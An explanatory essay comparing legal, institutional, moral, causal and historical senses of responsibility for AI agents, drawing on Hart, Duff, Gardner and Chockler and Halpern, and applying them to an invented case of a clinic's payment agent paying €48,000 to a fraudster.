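# Who answers for an AI agent: legal and institutional answerability compared with moral, causal and historical responsibility

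## The senses of "responsible", and one case to test them on

Law, moral philosophy and safety engineering all deal with responsibility for harm done by AI agents. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools, such as sending e-mail, changing a database or making a payment, with little or no human approval of each step. When one of these actions goes wrong, people who ask who is responsible often mean different things. A court wants to know who must answer for the loss and perhaps pay for it. An engineer wants to know what caused it, and the people who suffered it may want to know whom to blame. These questions need different evidence, and answering one may not answer the others.

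### Hart's sea captain

The usual way of separating the meanings comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whose *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) tells the story of a drunken sea captain. As captain, he was responsible for the people on his ship. He drank every night of his last voyage and was responsible for the sinking. Some people thought him insane, but doctors judged him responsible for his actions. He insisted that unusually bad winter storms were responsible. A criminal court found him responsible for his negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the lives and property lost. Hart adds that he is morally responsible for the deaths.

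In *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'*, a chapter of Pulman's collection *Hart on Responsibility*, Boxer (2014) labels each use of "responsible" in the story with one of Hart's four senses.

Role-responsibility covers the duties that come with a position. Hart used "role" loosely enough to include two friends on a mountain climb who agree that one will look after the food and the other the maps. But he doubted that every duty of a role counts as a responsibility. A soldier ordered to pick up a piece of litter has a duty, though few people would call it a responsibility. Hart's best guess was that the word fits duties that are fairly complex and need attention over a long period.

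Causal responsibility means having been a cause. The storms can be responsible in this sense as well as the captain, since a cause need not have a mind or be alive. Boxer relays Hart's suggestion that tense can help distinguish this sense from liability. When said of a living person, "she was responsible for the fire" usually states a cause, while "she is responsible for the fire" means she is still open to punishment, damages or blame.

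That openness to sanction is liability-responsibility, and it can be legal or moral. The doctors were judging the captain's capacity-responsibility, which is whether he had the mental abilities that make it fair to hold a person to account at all. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) identifies two such abilities at the core of Hart's argument: the ability to understand the considerations that bear on an action and the ability to direct one's own behaviour.

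A person can be responsible for an event in one sense but not in another. In the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, Johnson describes a driver who has a heart attack and so runs a stop sign. Her failure to stop caused the crash, but she may not deserve blame for it. Johnson typically looks for three things together before assigning blame: the person had the capacity, did something they were not supposed to do (such as failing in a role), and thereby caused the harm. A night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door, and so lets a burglar in, meets all three conditions.

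The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, working independently of Hart in the same decade, distinguished ten or eleven senses. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, prefers Hart's shorter list but argues that both men gave too much weight to sanctions and too little to the plainer ability to explain oneself, by offering a justification or an excuse, when someone asks why. A person can have that ability, and others can rightly call on it, even if no punishment follows.

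Gardner's complaint is a good reason to keep a separate word, answerability, for this sense. To be answerable for an act is to be someone whom others can properly require to give an account of it, whether or not blame or liability follows. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff built a theory of criminal law on the difference between having to answer for an act and being blamed or held liable for it. Answerability is legal when the account goes to a court or other legal authority, and institutional when it goes to an employer, regulator or auditor because of a role one holds. The forum is the body that can ask the questions and judge the answers.

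Hart's list leaves out historical responsibility, which has two forms. One concerns how an agent came to have the dispositions behind its act, and the other concerns who must bear the burden of earlier contributions and wrongs. Hart mentions incidents from earlier in the captain's career, but only as evidence of the man's character. He does not ask how the captain came to drink or who kept giving him ships. Philosophers disagree about whether how an agent's values formed matters to blame at all, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains. The burden of past wrongs is a separate dispute.

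### From sea captains to machines

Hart's captain was a human being. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adapts Hart's senses of "responsible" to cases that also involve machines. It starts from a sentence with three parts: "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O."

A can be an AI system, an individual human or an institution. O can be a decision, an action or an omission, and the team marks these words with an asterisk when the output is a machine's, so that nobody mistakes it for a human choice. O can also be a consequence, such as a collision or an injury. It helps to specify O, because a programmer may be responsible for a design decision without being liable for a later collision.

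The team put four senses of "responsible" between A and O, which differ slightly from Hart's. They kept causal responsibility and role-responsibility, made liability purely legal, and treated moral responsibility as a separate sense with two parts. An act is morally attributable to an actor who is its author and can therefore fairly be asked why they did it. An actor is morally accountable if they have also fallen short of a duty or of a standard of care and respect for others, and therefore deserve a response such as resentment or blame.

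Porter and colleagues leave out capacity-responsibility because they assume that the humans in their scenarios have normal mental capacities. This simplification is sensible when the actors are human, but capacity is exactly what people doubt in AI agents. Porter and colleagues therefore have to exclude AI systems from legal and moral responsibility on other grounds.

No legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so an AI system can have no legal duties and cannot be liable. The dominant view is still that AI systems cannot be morally responsible either. One argument for this view is that they "cannot choose not to act as they do". That argument is open to challenge, because philosophers have debated since Harry Frankfurt's work in 1969 whether moral responsibility requires the ability to do otherwise (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy covers the debate at length). But the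 view does not depend on that argument alone, since other writers point to a lack of sentience, consciousness, understanding, or the capacity to act from one's own reasons.

An AI system can therefore fill A only by being a cause or by having tasks, which are the thinnest kind of role-responsibility. A human can fill A in every sense, and so can an institution, since the law recognises institutions as legal persons and most philosophers who write on the subject accept them as moral agents. Porter and colleagues take a cautious version of that view, on which an institution's moral agency reduces to that of its members. For causal responsibility, A can also be something that isn't an actor, such as a storm or an earlier software fault.

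The senses also depend on one another. In this scheme, legal liability and moral attributability both require causal responsibility. Liability also requires a legal duty, and moral accountability requires a moral duty or standard. Each condition is necessary, but none is sufficient. People forget this so easily that NHS England, in guidance on investigating patient safety incidents, advised investigators to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. Porter and colleagues would rather keep the word and remember that causing something does not by itself make anyone legally or morally responsible for it.

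The link between cause and liability is looser than their summary suggests. Under vicarious liability, which they mention but leave out of their diagrams, an employer pays for a wrong that an employee committed. Someone's conduct must have caused the harm, but not necessarily that of the party that pays. Johnson goes further and describes strict liability as reaching people with no causal connection to the harm, but the company in her example does have one. It helped to cause the injury by selling a defective product, though it was not at fault because it had done everything possible to make the product safe.

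Confusing the senses of "responsible" can do harm. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues describe her as a "liability sink", the nearest human operator, who bears the legal consequences of a much wider failure. They propose first identifying everyone who was a cause or had a relevant role, and only then checking who meets the conditions for liability or blame.

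### What an AI agent is, and who stands behind it

"Agent" is nearly as hard to define as "responsible". Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition and compare the wordings of two leading companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, directs its own process and tool use. The difference matters for questions of responsibility because only OpenAI's wording mentions a party for whom the agent works.

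The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* defines an AI agent much as this section does, as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. It reserves the term "agentic AI" for systems of several co-ordinated agents that break a large task into parts and work on it over longer periods.

Up to four parties are involved with an agent. The developer trains the model, and the vendor builds the agent product on that model. The deployer runs the agent, and the principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. One party can have several of these roles. A clinic that runs an agent to pay its own suppliers is both deployer and principal. If the clinic instead hired an accounting firm that ran the agent, the firm would be the deployer and the clinic would still be the principal.

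### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Engineers call a system autonomous when it can operate without human guidance. Totschnig points out in *Fully autonomous AI* that this usage assumes the system has a fixed goal it did not choose. A self-driving car, for example, works out how to get somewhere safely and efficiently, but not whether to make the trip. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) applies the same idea to AI agents, which can determine and carry out a sequence of actions without step-by-step guidance.

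Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, and it depends on permission as well as skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* gives the example of a highly capable agent that has little autonomy because it must consult its user before each action. A deployer can therefore raise or lower an agent's autonomy by changing a setting, without changing the model.

Philosophers usually mean something stronger by "autonomy". Immanuel Kant defined it as the "property of the will by which it is a law to itself". A being that is autonomous in this sense decides for itself which goals or principles to act on. The University of Cape Town's *Self-Driving Cars & Care Bots* (2025) quotes Kant's definition in arguing that "independence" would be a better word for machines.

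*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) instead distinguishes delegated from autonomous systems by whether someone retains authority over them. On that account, a so-called autonomous car is delegated if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. An agent would also be delegated if its deployer can halt it or change its instructions, however long it runs unattended.

The argument that an agent acted autonomously, and so must itself be to blame, uses "autonomous" in two senses. The premise requires only the engineers' sense, but the conclusion requires one much closer to Kant's. Porter and colleagues warn that people and companies can use talk of transferring responsibility to a machine to escape their own. The mistake does not rule out a machine that is autonomous in the stronger sense. Totschnig argues that a general AI might come to change its own final goal, against the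 prevailing view that it could not rationally do so, but he does not claim that anyone can build such a system today.

### What an assurance framework is for

Before an organisation lets an agent spend its money, it needs grounds for relying on the agent. An assurance framework is a set of claims about a system, together with arguments and evidence meant to justify relying on it. One claim might be that the agent never pays into a changed bank account until a separate check has confirmed the change. The evidence might be test results and a record that the check is switched on in the version now running.

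*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an "autonomy certificate", which a third-party body would issue to an agent's developer to inform others about how the agent behaves. The certificate would help a buyer judge risk, but the buyer could not learn from it who must answer if the agent's behaviour later changes. To establish that, a framework also needs claims about responsibility, with separate evidence for each sense of the word.

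### The clinic's €48,000

In an invented case, a clinic uses an AI agent for its purchasing. A small vendor built the agent on another company's model and sold it to the clinic. The agent pays €48,000 to a fraudster who had forged a notice of new bank details. The notice reached the agent twice, by e-mail and through the portal that suppliers use to update their records. Either copy alone would have led the agent to pay.

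The agent normally ran a check on changed bank details that would have stopped the payment, but an update from the vendor had switched the check off nine days earlier. No one at the clinic reviewed the payment, because the clinic required human approval only for payments above €50,000 and this one was for €48,000. The only name in the log is that of a shared service account, a software login that more than one program or person can use. The agent's named owner, the employee on record as being in charge of it, was on leave.

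The fraudster is plainly both to blame and a cause, but that settles little about anyone else. The vendor's update, the clinic's threshold and the agent's own action are also possible causes. The two copies of the notice are harder to classify. The money would still have gone if only the e-mail or only the portal message had been removed, so a test based only on what would have happened without each copy would count neither as a cause.

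Porter and colleagues offer four criteria for assigning role-responsibility fairly: it should be clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The agent's named owner was on leave and could hardly have watched it that day, though the owner seems the obvious person to hold responsible, as the safety driver did in Arizona. To work out who had role-responsibility, it would be more useful to know whether the clinic had named a deputy, and whether anyone there had the job of reading the vendor's update notes, than to know who the named owner was.

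In law, the possible defendants are the clinic, the vendor, the developer and the fraudster, but not the agent. Fewer of them are likely to be liable in contract, because contractual duties generally bind only the parties to the contract. The clinic bought from the vendor and may have no contract with the model's developer. Blame depends on facts that the case does not yet include, such as whether anyone at the vendor knew, or could reasonably have foreseen, that the update would disable the check.

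The historical questions concern events before the nine days. The first is how the developer's training and the vendor's design led the agent to act on an unverified notice. The second is whether a party should now bear part of the loss because of its earlier choices, such as the clinic's decision to let payments under €50,000 go through without anyone seeing them.

| Sense | Question | Whom or what it can apply to | Evidence it needs | Who decides |
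|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | What brought the payment about? | People, institutions, AI agents, events | Both copies of the notice, the update history, the agent's settings, a reconstruction of the payment | Incident investigators; a court, if the parties dispute the cause |
| Role-responsibility and institutional answerability | Whose job was it, and to whom must they explain themselves? | People and institutions; AI agents have tasks only | Job descriptions, the owner's record, cover during leave, approval rules | Employer, regulator or auditor |
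| Legal answerability and liability | Who must answer in law, and must they pay or face punishment? | People and institutions | Contracts, legal duties, proof of breach and harm, any defence | Courts and other legal authorities |
| Capacity-responsibility | Does this party have the abilities that make it fair to hold it to account? | People; for AI agents, the dominant view is no | For people, medical and psychological findings; for AI agents, no agreed test | Courts, with expert advice; for AI agents, no settled forum |
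| Moral responsibility | Who owes reasons for what happened, and who deserves blame? | People and, on the prevailing view, institutions | What each party knew, could foresee and could have done differently | No official forum: the people affected, colleagues, the wider public |
| Historical responsibility: formation | How did the agent come to have the dispositions behind its act? | People; AI agents as a matter of explanation, with blame in dispute | Upbringing or manipulation for people; training and design records for AI agents | No official forum: whoever is judging the act |
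| Historical responsibility: past contributions and wrongs | Who should bear the burden of what happened earlier? | People, institutions, states | Records of earlier choices, benefits, warnings and harms | Legislatures, courts or the parties themselves, depending on the wrong |

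## Being called to answer and being found liable

### The damaged car

Someone who asks the clinic to explain the €48,000 payment has not yet accused it of anything. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, illustrates the difference between asking for an explanation and assigning blame with an example, lightly adapted here. A woman comes home to find her parked car badly dented, and a neighbour tells her that he drove into it. She shouldn't blame him straight away, since it may not have been his fault. But she can expect him to explain how it happened, and criticise him if he shrugs and walks off.

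At this point the neighbour is answerable. Whether he is also to blame depends on what he says next. He might say that he swerved because a small boy ran into the road. This is a justification, because he claims to have done the right thing in the circumstances. Or he might say that his steering suddenly failed, although he had looked after his car conscientiously. This is an excuse, because he had no good reason to hit her car but was not at fault.

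She may not believe him, or she may accept his story and still find it inadequate. Swerving to spare a snail would not justify the damage, and failed steering is a poor excuse if he never had his car checked. If he has nothing better to offer, she can blame him. Answerability therefore creates a presumption of blame, which a good enough explanation defeats. Duff calls the second stage "liability" in morals as well as in law, but it is clearer to keep that word for legal consequences and call their moral counterpart "blame".

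A person who offers an excuse admits that he did the thing in question. The neighbour might instead say "It wasn't me", either because Jones was driving or because he himself was at the wheel but unconscious from a fit he could not have foreseen. If either story is true, he has nothing to justify or excuse, because hitting the car was not something he did.

Gardner makes the same distinction with an example in which A hits B, and B knocks C over. If B simply fell against C, he "might as well have been a fridge", and C cannot ask for his reasons. If B lashed out at C because the blow provoked him and he mistook C for A, then he acted for a reason, however bad, and C can ask him for it. Even if B simply fell, he may have to answer for not shouting a warning, if a warning would have spared C.

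People sometimes care a great deal about which kind of reply they give. In the early 1990s, English courts convicted several women of murder for killing men who had abused them. Gardner notes in *The Mark of Responsibility* that some of them could have pleaded diminished responsibility, using psychiatric evidence of what the abuse had done to them. That was the easier plea, but their campaigners wanted the defence of provocation, which would also have reduced murder to manslaughter. A woman who pleads diminished responsibility attributes the killing to her disturbed condition, while one who pleads provocation argues that she had good reason to become as angry as she did, and so presents herself as someone who can explain her actions.

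### Having to answer before anyone has shown fault

In a criminal trial, the duty to answer usually starts later than it does between neighbours. On a charge of wounding, the prosecution must first prove that the defendant caused the wound (the guilty act, or *actus reus*) and that he did so intentionally or recklessly (the guilty mind, or *mens rea*). Until it has proved both, he has no offence to answer for, though he may be wise to respond to strong evidence. After that he needs a defence, such as self-defence or duress. He only has to produce enough evidence to raise a reasonable doubt, and the prosecution must then disprove the defence.

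Duff concludes that moral answerability is typically strict, meaning that it arises before anyone has shown fault. Someone who breaks a vase because a child barged into him is blameless, and so is someone who takes an umbrella he reasonably believes is his own, but the owner still expects an explanation. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has since developed a theory of strict moral answerability.

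Some criminal offences require a defendant to answer for what he did but let him avoid liability if his answer is good enough. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the prosecution can establish unlawful possession without proving that the defendant knew he had a controlled drug, but section 28 gives him a defence if he neither believed nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, that it was one. Similarly, until 2005, section 8(1) of the Food Safety Act 1990 made it an offence to sell food that did not meet safety requirements, and the prosecution did not have to prove that the seller had been careless. Section 21 gave a defence to a seller who "took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence", and that defence is still available for offences that remain in the Act.

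These rules make answerability strict, but not liability. Where liability is strict, a defendant cannot escape it by showing that he was not at fault. The 1971 Act replaced a 1964 Act under which a man who reasonably believed that the powder in his pocket was baking powder was guilty if it was a listed drug. The Licensing Act 1872 goes further, since a person can be guilty of being found drunk in the highway even if police officers carried him there.

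Duff thinks it unjust to convict people who could not have known the relevant facts, or who did nothing voluntary to bring the offence about. He also sees why legislators are tempted to allow such convictions, since it is much harder to prove what a shopkeeper knew than that she sold bad food. If prosecutors always had to prove both, more guilty defendants would contest the charge or escape it, and the law would deter less. Strict answerability is a compromise that spares prosecutors some of this work but still lets a blameless defendant win an acquittal. In *Strict Liability and Strict Responsibility*, Duff (2024) allows that even strict liability can be just when the facts the prosecution must prove already amount to proof of fault.

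### The presumption of innocence

Critics object that strict answerability conflicts with the presumption of innocence. They argue that the state should have to prove guilt, and that innocent people should not have to prove their innocence, or even give evidence of it, to escape punishment.

Duff replies to critics that defendants already have to produce evidence of self-defence or duress, and this does not seem objectionable. He also argues that strict answerability brings criminal responsibility closer to moral responsibility, as many people believe it should be, because people already have to answer morally for harm they caused by accident by explaining it.

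The comparison with self-defence is weaker than it seems. A defendant has to raise self-defence only after the prosecution has shown that he wounded someone intentionally or recklessly, which is normally wrong, but a man with a packet in his pocket may have done nothing wrong. The moral comparison is stronger, but the owner of a vase cannot send anyone to prison for a poor explanation. Duff accepts that such differences matter, and concludes only that a full account of them might still justify some kinds of strict criminal answerability.

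How much the defendant has to show also matters. The wording of section 28 requires the accused to "prove" his ignorance. In *R v Lambert* (2001), as the Law Gazette reported, the House of Lords held that courts could read the section as imposing only an evidential burden, which means that the defendant must produce some evidence of ignorance and the prosecution must then disprove it. That part of the judgment was not strictly binding, but Loveless, Allen and Derry treat it as the law in *Complete Criminal Law*. In *R v Munaj Alaur Rab Choudhury : R v Zaheer Abbas* (2008), the Court of Appeal quashed a conviction because the judge had told the jury that the defendant bore the heavier burden of proving ignorance. Duff also finds the lighter burden easier to reconcile with the presumption of innocence.

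The Lords did not reduce every burden of this kind. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* includes a drink-driving case in which they required the accused to prove that he would probably not have driven, partly because he knew far more about this than the prosecution did. Civil courts have their own rules on the burden of proof, but the same reasoning is relevant to a vendor that has changed its own software.

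### Gardner's basic responsibility

The neighbour can explain the dent because he acts for reasons and can say what they were. Gardner calls this ability basic responsibility. People justify what they did by giving reasons for the act itself, or excuse it by giving reasons for the belief or emotion that led to it. In Gardner's example, a man strays onto the set of an action film, takes the fighting for real and injures someone in what he thinks is self-defence. He has no good reason to injure anyone, but he has good reason to be afraid.

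A person with a feeble excuse has basic responsibility just as much as a person with a strong one. But basic responsibility includes the ability to explain an act without inventing reasons that one did not have at the time. People invent them anyway, and Gardner takes this as a sign of how badly they want to count as responsible.

An AI agent can generate a plausible explanation of a payment on request, regardless of what led it to pay, so a fluent answer in the log doesn't show that reasons can guide the agent at all or that the reasons it gave guided this payment. By this standard, the explanation would be evidence of basic responsibility only if both were true.

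No legislature can confer the ability to explain oneself either. Gardner contrasts this ability with consequential responsibility, which means having to bear the unwelcome consequences of a wrong, such as punishment or a duty to compensate or explain. A statute or contract can create consequential responsibility and place it on a chosen party. But a statute that declared babies responsible for their actions would create only a legal fiction. If a legislature made AI agents legal persons, courts could treat them as answerable, but the agents would be no more able to explain themselves than before.

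Gardner relies on the contrast between being called to answer and being found liable when he complains that Hart and Feinberg gave too much weight to sanctions. Feinberg treated being a responsible agent as a status that rules confer, like an official's power to marry people. Gardner objects that Feinberg then cannot explain why no rule could make a baby a responsible agent. Hart recognised that being a responsible agent was an ability, but he saw moral importance in it only as a condition of blame and punishment under "morality as at present understood".

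Against this, Gardner sides with the philosopher J. R. Lucas, who pointed out that people often ask "Why did you do it?" because they want to understand. A rational being also wants to have a good answer, even when the answer has no consequences. Gardner would hesitate to abolish trials even if courts could no longer punish anyone or award damages, because he sees value in people accounting for themselves in public. He accepts that people also offer excuses to avoid punishment, but he thinks this is a shallower explanation.

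If Gardner is right, a company that has compensated everyone may still owe them an explanation. But the argument is weaker for companies than for people because, as Gardner remarks in passing, the point about what rational beings want arguably does not apply to corporations. The case for making a company explain itself may therefore have to rest on other people's interest in knowing what happened.

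### Answering for an act whose reasons were someone else's

People have basic responsibility only for their own actions. Consequential responsibility can extend to other people's actions, and Gardner includes a duty to explain among its possible consequences. Employers, parents and government ministers can all be in this position. A minister who has to account for a civil servant's mistake can report what the civil servant was thinking and give her own reasons for how she ran the department. But she cannot give reasons of her own for the mistake, because she did not make it.

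On Gardner's account, someone can bear the consequences of a wrong only if there is a wrongdoer, and only a being with basic responsibility can be a wrongdoer. If the AI agent lacks basic responsibility, it has done no wrong for the clinic to answer for, so the clinic is not in the position of a minister answering for a civil servant. Gardner says the same of a storm that damages an insured house. The insurer has to pay, but only because its policy requires it, since the storm did nothing wrong.

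The clinic's duty to answer must then have another basis. The clinic could be answering for its own conduct in deploying the agent. The law could treat the payment the agent made as the clinic's own act. Or the clinic could have agreed to bear the risk, as an insurer does. In each case, people can require an account from the clinic without first deciding whether the agent had reasons.

### What the clinic and the vendor could say

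People can ask the clinic for an explanation without first proving that it was at fault. They need only show that €48,000 left the clinic's account and that an agent the clinic had put to work sent it. A bank statement and the agent's log would normally be enough, but here the shared service account leaves a gap in the evidence. Those entitled to ask would include the clinic's owners or funders and, if the money was meant to settle an invoice, the supplier still waiting for it. An employer, regulator or auditor may have its own power to demand an explanation.

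The clinic could deny that its agent made the payment and say that another program or person used the shared account. The facts of the case rule this out. If it were true, the clinic would not have to excuse the payment, but it would probably still have to explain why it let several users share a login.

"The AI did it" is much closer to "the steering failed" than to a denial. The driver who says the steering failed admits that he hit the car, and he then has to explain how well he maintained the steering. The clinic would likewise have to explain how it chose, configured and supervised the agent.

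The clinic can hardly justify paying a fraudster. Its best excuse is that it reasonably believed a working check protected every change of bank details. Whether that belief was reasonable depends on what the vendor had told it, and on whether anyone at the clinic read the update notes or tested the check after updates. The clinic could add that its staff had no time to review every payment below €50,000, which would be a respectable reason if there were hundreds of these a month but a weak one if there were three.

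The clinic might also compare itself to a shopkeeper who sells food that someone else made. Under section 21 of the Food Safety Act, a seller who neither prepared nor imported the food can establish the due-diligence defence in a special way for certain offences. The clinic did not build the agent, which should count somewhat in its favour when people judge its excuse. But it chose the approval threshold, so the comparison covers only part of its conduct.

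The vendor, by contrast, has to answer for the update. Someone must show that the update switched off the check and that the clinic's agent was running the updated version when it paid. The vendor's release records and the clinic's version history should establish both. Questions about what the vendor knew and how carefully it tested come later, when it gives its explanation. Under the rule for wounding, the clinic would first have to prove that the vendor was careless, largely from records that only the vendor holds.

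The vendor could not deny what its update did, but it might justify the change by showing that the check had a flaw that exposed suppliers' bank details, and that it had told customers to confirm any new details by phone until it could fix the problem. If that warning was one line in a long release note, the clinic could accept the reason for the change and still reject the justification. The vendor could instead offer an excuse, saying that it had tested the update properly and that the check switched off only in combination with an unusual setting at the clinic, which it had no reason to expect. Test records from the time would support this excuse much better than a later assurance.

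If both excuses succeed, neither the clinic nor the vendor deserves blame, although each had something to answer for. The €48,000 would still be missing, and a rule of strict liability could make one of them pay it.

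## Causal responsibility: showing what made a difference

### The but-for test and the second notice

Before anyone can assess the clinic's and the vendor's excuses, someone has to work out what each contributed to the payment. The usual starting point is the but-for test, under which one event is a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. The vendor's update passes, because without it the check would have been running and would have stopped the €48,000 payment. The agent's action and the fraudster's decision to forge the notice also pass. The clinic's approval threshold is less certain. With a limit of €40,000, someone would have looked at the payment but might have approved it.

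Both copies of the forged notice fail the test, since either alone would have led the agent to pay. Taken literally, the test implies that neither copy contributed to the payment.

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern describe the same problem in an election that a candidate wins 11 to 0. Changing any one vote would not change the winner, so no voter is a but-for cause of the victory. They also borrow a story in which two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle.

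### A necessary element of a sufficient set

For cases like these, Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright developed from an idea by Hart and Tony Honoré. Under this test, a factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a set of actual conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome.

One such set contains the e-mailed notice, the switched-off check, the approval threshold and the agent's permission to pay. Together, these were enough to bring about the payment even without the portal message. The other three would not have been enough without the e-mail, so the e-mail is a cause. The portal message is also a cause, because the same reasoning applies to a set that contains it instead of the e-mail.

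The absence of the agent's named owner, who was on leave, is not part of any such set. Payments below €50,000 went through without review whether or not the owner was at work, so the absence did not contribute.

The NESS test identifies whether something was *a* cause, and Porter and colleagues choose it partly to avoid arguing about which cause was most important. They accept that the test can give the wrong answer when two things share a cause. Suppose the vendor's update had also changed the format of the agent's log. Every bad payment after the update would then be logged in the new format, although the format caused none of them. An investigator could check this by changing only the format back and seeing whether the bad payments stop.

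### Setting variables by intervention

Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl built a definition of causation on this idea in 2001. They represent a situation as a set of variables, with an equation for each that gives its value in terms of the others. To model an intervention, they set one variable to a chosen value, ignoring its equation, and use the remaining equations to work out what follows.

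A small model of the clinic has four variables. *E* is 1 if the e-mailed notice arrives, *P* is 1 if the portal message arrives, and *S* is 1 if the check is switched off. The agent pays (*Pay* = 1) exactly when *S* is 1 and at least one of *E* and *P* is 1. In the actual case, all four were 1.

Under the definition, the e-mail caused the payment if three conditions hold. First, the e-mail and the payment must both have happened. Second, there must be some way of fixing other variables so that the payment depends on the e-mail. Setting *P* to 0 does this, because the agent then pays if *E* is 1 and does not pay if *E* is 0. Third, the cause must contain nothing superfluous, which rules out "the e-mail arrived and it was a Tuesday".

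Without a further restriction, Billy's throw would wrongly qualify as a cause of the broken bottle under the second requirement, because whether the bottle breaks depends on his throw if Suzy doesn't throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore add that, with the supposed cause in place, the outcome must still occur under the imagined change, even if we restore any of the variables along the causal path to their actual values. Billy's rock never actually hit the bottle. If we remove Suzy's throw but keep that fact fixed, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw was not a cause.

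The same reasoning could apply to the clinic. If the agent had read both notices before it changed the bank details, both would be causes. But if it had changed the details because of the e-mail and found nothing left to change when it opened the portal message, the portal message, like Billy's rock, would not be a cause. An investigator would need the times of the log entries to tell these cases apart. The rest of this section assumes that the agent read both notices first.

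### A degree of responsibility

Under this definition, causation is all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, which is 0 for a factor that was not a cause and 1/(*k* + 1) for a cause, where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause.

In the 11–0 election, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes decisive, so each voter scores 1/6. If the result had been 6–5, each of the winner's six voters would have scored 1. One other change, removing the portal message, makes the payment depend on the e-mail, so the e-mail scores 1/2. The payment depends on the switched-off check without any other change, so the check scores 1.

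| Factor | But-for test | NESS test | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-mailed notice | Fails | Passes | 1/2 |
| Portal message | Fails | Passes | 1/2 |
| Fraudster's decision to send both | Passes | Passes | 1 |
| Vendor's update, which switched off the check | Passes | Passes | 1 |
| Approval threshold, if a reviewer would have caught the forgery | Passes | Passes | 1 |
| Named owner's leave | Fails | Fails | 0 |

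These numbers add up to far more than 1, so they are not shares of the loss. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. A voter in a 1–0 election and a voter on the winning side of a 100–99 election both score 1, although the second voter can reasonably feel that many others were involved.

They suggest weighting the variables to handle another kind of case, where one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. Their figures don't quite work, because they let the porch bear 999 pounds. Either load alone would then be safe, so both people score 1 with or without weights. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, either load alone would break it, and weighting would change the scores from 1/2 each to 0.9 and 0.1.

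The score also depends on the choice of model. In the simplest model of the broken bottle, Suzy scores 1/2. In the more detailed one, she scores 1 if we allow the possibility that Billy's perfectly aimed rock misses, and 1/2 if we rule that out as unreasonable. Anyone who reports such a score for an AI agent should therefore publish the model used to calculate it.

Engineers can use the measure before anything goes wrong. While the clinic's check was still running, it would have scored 1 for stopping any forged notice for less than €50,000, meaning that nothing else would have stopped one. With a second, independent check, each would have scored 1/2, and the clinic could have lost either one and still stopped the notice.

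### Blame as expected responsibility

Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which depends on what a party believed before it acted. It is the average of the party's degree of responsibility across the situations it thought possible, weighted by the probability it gave each one.

They illustrate the difference with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and none of whom knows which one. When the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. But each thought there was a one-in-ten chance that he had the live bullets, so each has degree of blame 1/10.

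Suppose that when the vendor released the update, it thought there was a 3% chance of a payment like the clinic's, in which the update would be critical. The vendor's degree of blame is then 0.03 × 1 + 0.97 × 0 = 0.03, even though its update scored 1 for responsibility.

A vendor that had never thought about the risk would have a blame of 0, so this measure gives vendors a reason not to think about risks. Chockler and Halpern offer a partial remedy. In their example, a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame is 0 when calculated from what the doctor actually believed. But the danger is well documented, and a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about it and checked. The blame is high if it is calculated from the beliefs the doctor should have had.

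If a routine test would have led the vendor to raise its estimate to 30%, its blame based on that estimate would be 0.3. The formula cannot determine which tests count as routine, though that choice decides whether the blame is 0.03 or 0.3. A 3% risk is also not necessarily small. A vendor that sent the same update to a thousand similar clinics, and estimated a 3% chance of such a payment at each, should have expected about thirty such payments.

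### What the numbers leave open

Courts do not divide damages by Chockler and Halpern's degree-of-responsibility scores. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle together, each scores 1/2, but American law often lets the owner recover the whole $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money, as Chockler and Halpern point out. English law sometimes accepts proof that the defendant materially contributed to the harm when the claimant cannot satisfy the but-for test.

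Lawyers may also disagree with the structural model about what counts as a cause. In an example from Hart and Honoré, one man throws a lit cigarette near a forest, and as the fire is about to go out, another deliberately pours oil on it. Hart and Honoré regard only the second man as a cause of the forest fire. Under the structural model, the first man is also a cause if the second would not have started a fire without him. Following Hart and Honoré, the vendor could argue that a fraudster's deliberate act came between its update and the loss. The clinic would have a good reply, because the check existed to stop deliberate fraud.

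Neither number is enough to assign blame in the ordinary moral sense, because Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the person. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they think judging his decision morally also requires knowing what else he could have done and what would have followed.

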